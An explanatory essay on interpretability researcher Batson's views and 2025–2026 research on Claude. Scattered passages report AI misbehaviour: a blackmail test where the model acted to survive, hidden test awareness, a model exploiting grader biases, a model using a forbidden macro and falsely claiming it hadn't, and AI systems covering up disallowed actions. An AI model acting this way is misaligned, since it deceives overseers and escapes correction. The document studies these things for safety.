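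Batson finds some hope in being able to rerun a model with one fact changed. Jurors can't forget evidence that a judge excludes after they hear it, but you can remove it from what a model reads. You can find causes this way without trusting the model's explanation or looking inside the model. But a model's answers can vary from run to run, so one changed answer proves little. Removing the word "Texas" also doesn't help much if the file still contains a Houston address.

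Batson had thought of another proposal that morning, in which one model reads everything and writes a statement of the facts, and a different model makes the judgment from that statement alone. Neither model is transparent, but everything that passes between them is text that people can read. He immediately conceded that if the first model is biased against Texans, it may describe them less favorably, and the second model can pick up on this. The two ideas work better together, because a court could have the statement written twice, once with the defendant's home state changed, and compare the wording.

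Frazier wondered about a panel of AI judges, and Batson said that in mathematics, asking a model the same question a hundred times and taking its most common answer improved results a great deal. If there are two possible verdicts and a model is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the majority of 11 runs is right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs more than 99.9% of the time. But as Batson said, this works when the errors are more or less random. Taking the majority would not remove a bias that is present in every run, such as one against Texans.

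He also said he would like human judges to have to write rulings that seem at least as reasonable to another party as the ones a system of AIs produces. This is the weakest of his suggestions by his own standards, because a ruling that seems reasonable is an explanation in the Serena Williams sense, and models are very good at writing those.

### The assistant character and consciousness

The gap between what a model says about itself and what happens inside it matters more when people ask Claude about its inner life. In the summer of 2025, Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* reported that Claude 4 called itself "genuinely uncertain" whether it was conscious, and described its existence as a series of separate moments, with the whole conversation present to it at once.

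Batson said that a chat is a conversation between a human character and an assistant character, and that "the simulator writes the assistant character". The simulator is the underlying language model, and the assistant character is what users know as Claude. The model can write a thoughtful late-night talk about consciousness just as it can write a Parisian's lines for someone practising French. He concluded that no conversation with the model could settle whether it is conscious.

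He also described a finding that the model's internal representation of the assistant character is linked to robots, science-fiction films and news stories about ChatGPT. So when Claude describes what it is like to be an AI, it can draw on many earlier descriptions, most of them fictional. Anthropic also affects the answer more directly, by giving Claude standing instructions to say that it is uncertain and to be open to the subject.

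This is a good reason not to treat Claude's statements about itself as testimony. It isn't evidence that the model has no feelings, because a novelist who invents a character's feelings still has feelings. Anthropic has since moved towards comparing the model to a method actor playing Claude instead. Its research on emotions describes internal representations that link emotional situations to behaviour. The company doesn't specify how Claude should act in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human emotional response from its training data. The method actor comparison makes the writer and the character harder to separate than Batson's phrase suggests.

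Lindsey told the magazine that when Claude describes its conscious experience, it is more likely than not "making stuff up", but that it was becoming possible to test this. He and Batson were studying whether a model can access what it previously "thought". In a study published in October 2025, Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a chosen concept into the running model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. So models have a little access to their own states, and Batson's "it didn't know" may not hold for every kind of question. But the test worked only because Lindsey knew what he had inserted, which supports Batson's view that talking to the model isn't enough. The result also doesn't show that the model feels anything.

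Batson said the model could be like an oyster or a mussel, with no ability to reflect. Such an animal has nerves and muscles and "does stuff", perhaps without a central nervous system. The article uses this comparison in discussing the blackmail experiment, where the model acted as if it wanted to survive. The comparison is a fair reminder that an organism can protect itself without reflecting. It is less helpful on consciousness, because whether oysters feel anything is an open question.

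Others in the article gave the possibility more weight. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, put the chance that Claude has some level of consciousness at roughly 15%. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued in 2023 that language models lacked several things most theories of consciousness require, such as continuity over time and unified agency with goals. He still thought serious candidates for consciousness might well exist within a decade.

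Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, wants people to avoid making models suffer, in case they can. If they turn out not to be conscious, he says, "we lost nothing". The neuroscientist Anil Seth would disagree that nothing is lost. He thinks AI that merely seems conscious can be socially disruptive, and that companies encourage people to believe it is conscious just by raising the question. He notes that nobody wonders whether AlphaFold, a very sophisticated system that predicts protein shapes, is conscious. He attributes the difference to language, which makes people quick to see a mind.

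## 2026: later interviews, criticism and the fate of his forecasts

In January 2026 Batson talked to MIT Technology Review about an experiment Anthropic had reported in July 2025. Claude answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. According to the magazine, the team found that one part of the model answers that bananas are yellow, and another part answers that the statement "bananas are yellow" is true. You might expect Claude instead to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question.

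### How Claude checks a statement

The experiment appears in Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Batson co-wrote. The paper's main purpose was to explain attention, the biggest gap in the March maps.

Attention consists of many small units called heads. A head computes a score for each pair of words, and it carries more information between the pairs that score highest. The researchers split this score into contributions from pairs of features. In the notation of the 2024 dictionary, it is roughly

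$$\mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W\,\mathbf{x}_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\;\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_q$ holds the activations at the word that receives information, $\mathbf{x}_k$ holds those at the word that may supply it, and $W$ is a table of numbers that the head learned in training. Each term shows how much one feature at the first word attracts or repels one feature at the second. (The full sum also has terms for the dictionary's constant and for whatever the dictionary misses.)

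In the banana question, two groups of heads connect the colour to the word "banana". The "concordance heads" connect them more strongly when the colour is yellow and less strongly when it is red, and the "discordance heads" do the reverse. The concordance heads turn on a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes", and the discordance heads turn on a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Claude first works out the banana's colour and then compares, as they had expected.

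The researchers tested this with the yellow banana. They turned up one "red" feature and turned down one "yellow" feature at the point where these heads read the colour. Even moderate changes flipped Claude's answer from yes to no, but changing a no to a yes took more force. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and all have to agree for it to be accepted, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. People can similarly see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

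Claude also seems to use the same heads to check sums. When it judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, the heads respond to 18 and 23 being five apart, and again there is no clear sign that Claude computes the answer first.

The magazine's version slightly simplifies the finding. The researchers traced yes-or-no questions, so their maps don't include the part that would name the colour if you asked for it directly. The two parts also never disagreed in the experiment. The experiment shows how Claude could contradict itself, but not how often this happens.

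### Pizza on page 5, pasta on page 17

Batson explained the result by comparing the model to a book. If page 5 says the best food is pizza and page 17 says it is pasta, it makes little sense to ask what the book really thinks. Similarly, when Claude gives two contradictory answers, different parts of the model may have produced them, so Claude may not have changed its mind.

This is a problem for alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Testing for alignment relies on the model having some coherence. If Claude says in a test that it would never deceive a customer, the developers hope to learn something about the emails it will write to customers. If separate parts of the model answer the test and write the emails, they may learn very little. Batson also warned that Claude may "wander off" in the middle of a conversation, leaving the user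 talking to something else. In the terms he used in 2025, the underlying model would have stopped writing the assistant character that Anthropic had trained and tested.

A month later, Lewis-Kraus (2026) described what may be an example in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius complained about an employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, and said it had phoned Andon's main office, which doesn't exist. It then said it had visited Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the Simpsons. Eventually it went back to running the shop. This is roughly what wandering off would look like to a user, but the article describes only Claudius's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether a different part of the model had taken over.

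Batson's own remark in the opening of that article is much lighter. He told Lewis-Kraus that he usually says "please" and "thank you" to Claude at home, and is less polite to it at work. The remark doesn't show whether he thinks Claude minds.

The book analogy is imperfect because Claude, unlike a book, keeps adding text, and what it has already written affects what comes next. Once it has named pizza as the best food, it is more likely to stick to pizza for the rest of the conversation. The same process can compound errors, since Claude may build on an invented phone call as easily as on a real one.

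The pages of a book also don't share any machinery, whereas Claude's features for smallness work in three languages and its concordance heads check statements about both fruit and arithmetic. So the banana experiment is some evidence that the model is more unified than a book. What matters for alignment is how much more unified it is, and neither the experiment nor the analogy can show that.

### Neel Nanda's criticisms

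The January article also quoted a critic, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and thinks the attempt to explain models fully has stalled. He had already acted on this view. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and would instead try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well.

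Nanda also sees value in Anthropic's work. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), his first example of influential work was the Anthropic team's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

His other criticism is that Anthropic studies stand-ins rather than the models people use. This is true of the March 2025 maps, which come from a replacement model, but the researchers then ran their interventions, such as switching off "rabbit", on Claude itself. The criticism applies even less to the banana experiment. Kamath and colleagues used a trained dictionary to read Claude's activations, but they didn't trace a replacement model, and the heads they described and changed are Claude's own.

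I think this reply is good as far as it goes, but an intervention can only test something that the researchers have already found.

It can't reveal what the dictionary or the replacement model left out. In an example from the July paper, Claude picks 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War. The researchers traced the choice to "correct answer" features on 1945, but they couldn't fully explain how Claude recognised the right year, because part of the path ran through activity their dictionary didn't capture.

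Redundancy also makes interventions harder to interpret. In another case, Claude read about an Aunt Sally and completed a later "Aunt" with "Sally". To stop this, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that a later head compensates when an earlier one is disabled, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that a map is wrong.

On the first criticism, Anthropic's team has since moved closer to Nanda's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, he wrote, the team had shifted substantially towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also looking for ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

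Lindsey attributes the change to urgency, not failure. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good reasons to change course whether or not the old programme had stalled, but a team close to a full explanation would probably have been more reluctant to change.

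Batson himself acknowledged the limits in his talk of 31 August 2026, subtitled "From Art Towards Science". In the abstract, he calls the current work "artisanal". The team has tied some of a model's behaviour to specific parts, but there is still no strong theory of how the data, the model's design and the training give rise to these structures. The banana heads are an example, since researchers know what they do and can reverse their output but can't say why training produced them. Batson offered his audience open problems that mathematicians could study in toy models. A theory might let researchers predict what they will find in a new model, instead of having to look case by case as they do now.

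### Turning activations into sentences

Batson also co-wrote *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text and describes them in words. The second is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals.

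The researchers measure the match by the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. They first train the copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The summaries seem to keep the descriptions readable, because some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text while the score went up.

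The team tried the method on the old couplet about the carrot, using Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model as it ran. Claude wrote of hunger "like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and one attempt ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

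Two other cases come from Anthropic's checks of Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

In the other case, Claude had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then went back to its own result. A map of the features involved supported this.

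The method's most important use so far is checking whether a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 sets of real tests, more than 5% of answers counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 sets Claude never mentioned a test in its written answers.

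These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly Claude believes anything. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long answer.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't contain. The general theme is right more often than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. The copy of the model that writes the descriptions may also infer something plausible that the original model never represented, so Nanda's complaint about stand-ins applies here too.

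### The forecasts so far

Batson gave two of his 2025 forecasts a year or two to come true, so by December 2026 only the first year has passed.

Batson's prediction that models would help to interpret models has come true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive was to score well with the automatic grader used in training by exploiting the grader's supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. With the new method, Sonnet could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Feature dictionaries didn't reliably help. The forecast was fairly safe, since Claude 3 Opus was already grading feature labels in 2024, but running a whole investigation is a much bigger job.

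On Lawfare, Batson predicted that interpretability would begin to explain complex decisions within a year or two. He said only "begin," so the Russian answers and the rigged tool probably fulfill the prediction, as does the case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The decoded text described that line as a way to mislead the grader.

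But these descriptions show what a model represents at one moment and, according to the researchers, can't reveal the algorithms it uses. By Batson's distinction, they are closer to explainability than to interpretability unless something else confirms the mechanism, as the feature map did for the rigged tool. None of these cases explains how a model plans a large program, which he had told Pushkin he really wanted to know.

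Batson made his boldest forecast to Fortune in March 2025, when he said that within "another year or two" we would know more about how models think than about how people do. The two years end in March 2027, and the forecast is hard to judge because there is no common scale for comparing the two kinds of knowledge. It may already be true for narrow questions, such as how Claude judges a statement about a banana, but it looks too optimistic for thinking in general. Batson says that the field lacks a strong theory, and his team has turned much of its effort to other goals.

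### What he has said about risk

In June 2025 Batson told Pushkin that understanding more about AI had made him less worried about it, and that he wasn't yet worried about "today's models". He also raised the danger of an AI henchman that carries out a bad person's orders, a problem that making the model more obedient would not solve.

Understanding how a model works can be reassuring. Claude's false account of carrying the one is less alarming once you know it probably wasn't a lie. But looking inside a model can also make its behavior seem worse. In the macro case, the line in the program might have passed for a careless mistake if the researchers hadn't decoded the internal activity that accompanied it.

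The incidents Lindsey cites are more serious than Batson's examples from 2025. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. His team now helps investigate such cases, because the important question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's *Alignment* page (2026) also lists a 9 October report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and in the company's internal use.

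Batson was talking about the models of June 2025, so these incidents don't show that he was wrong. He has apparently not said publicly since then whether he is still as unworried.
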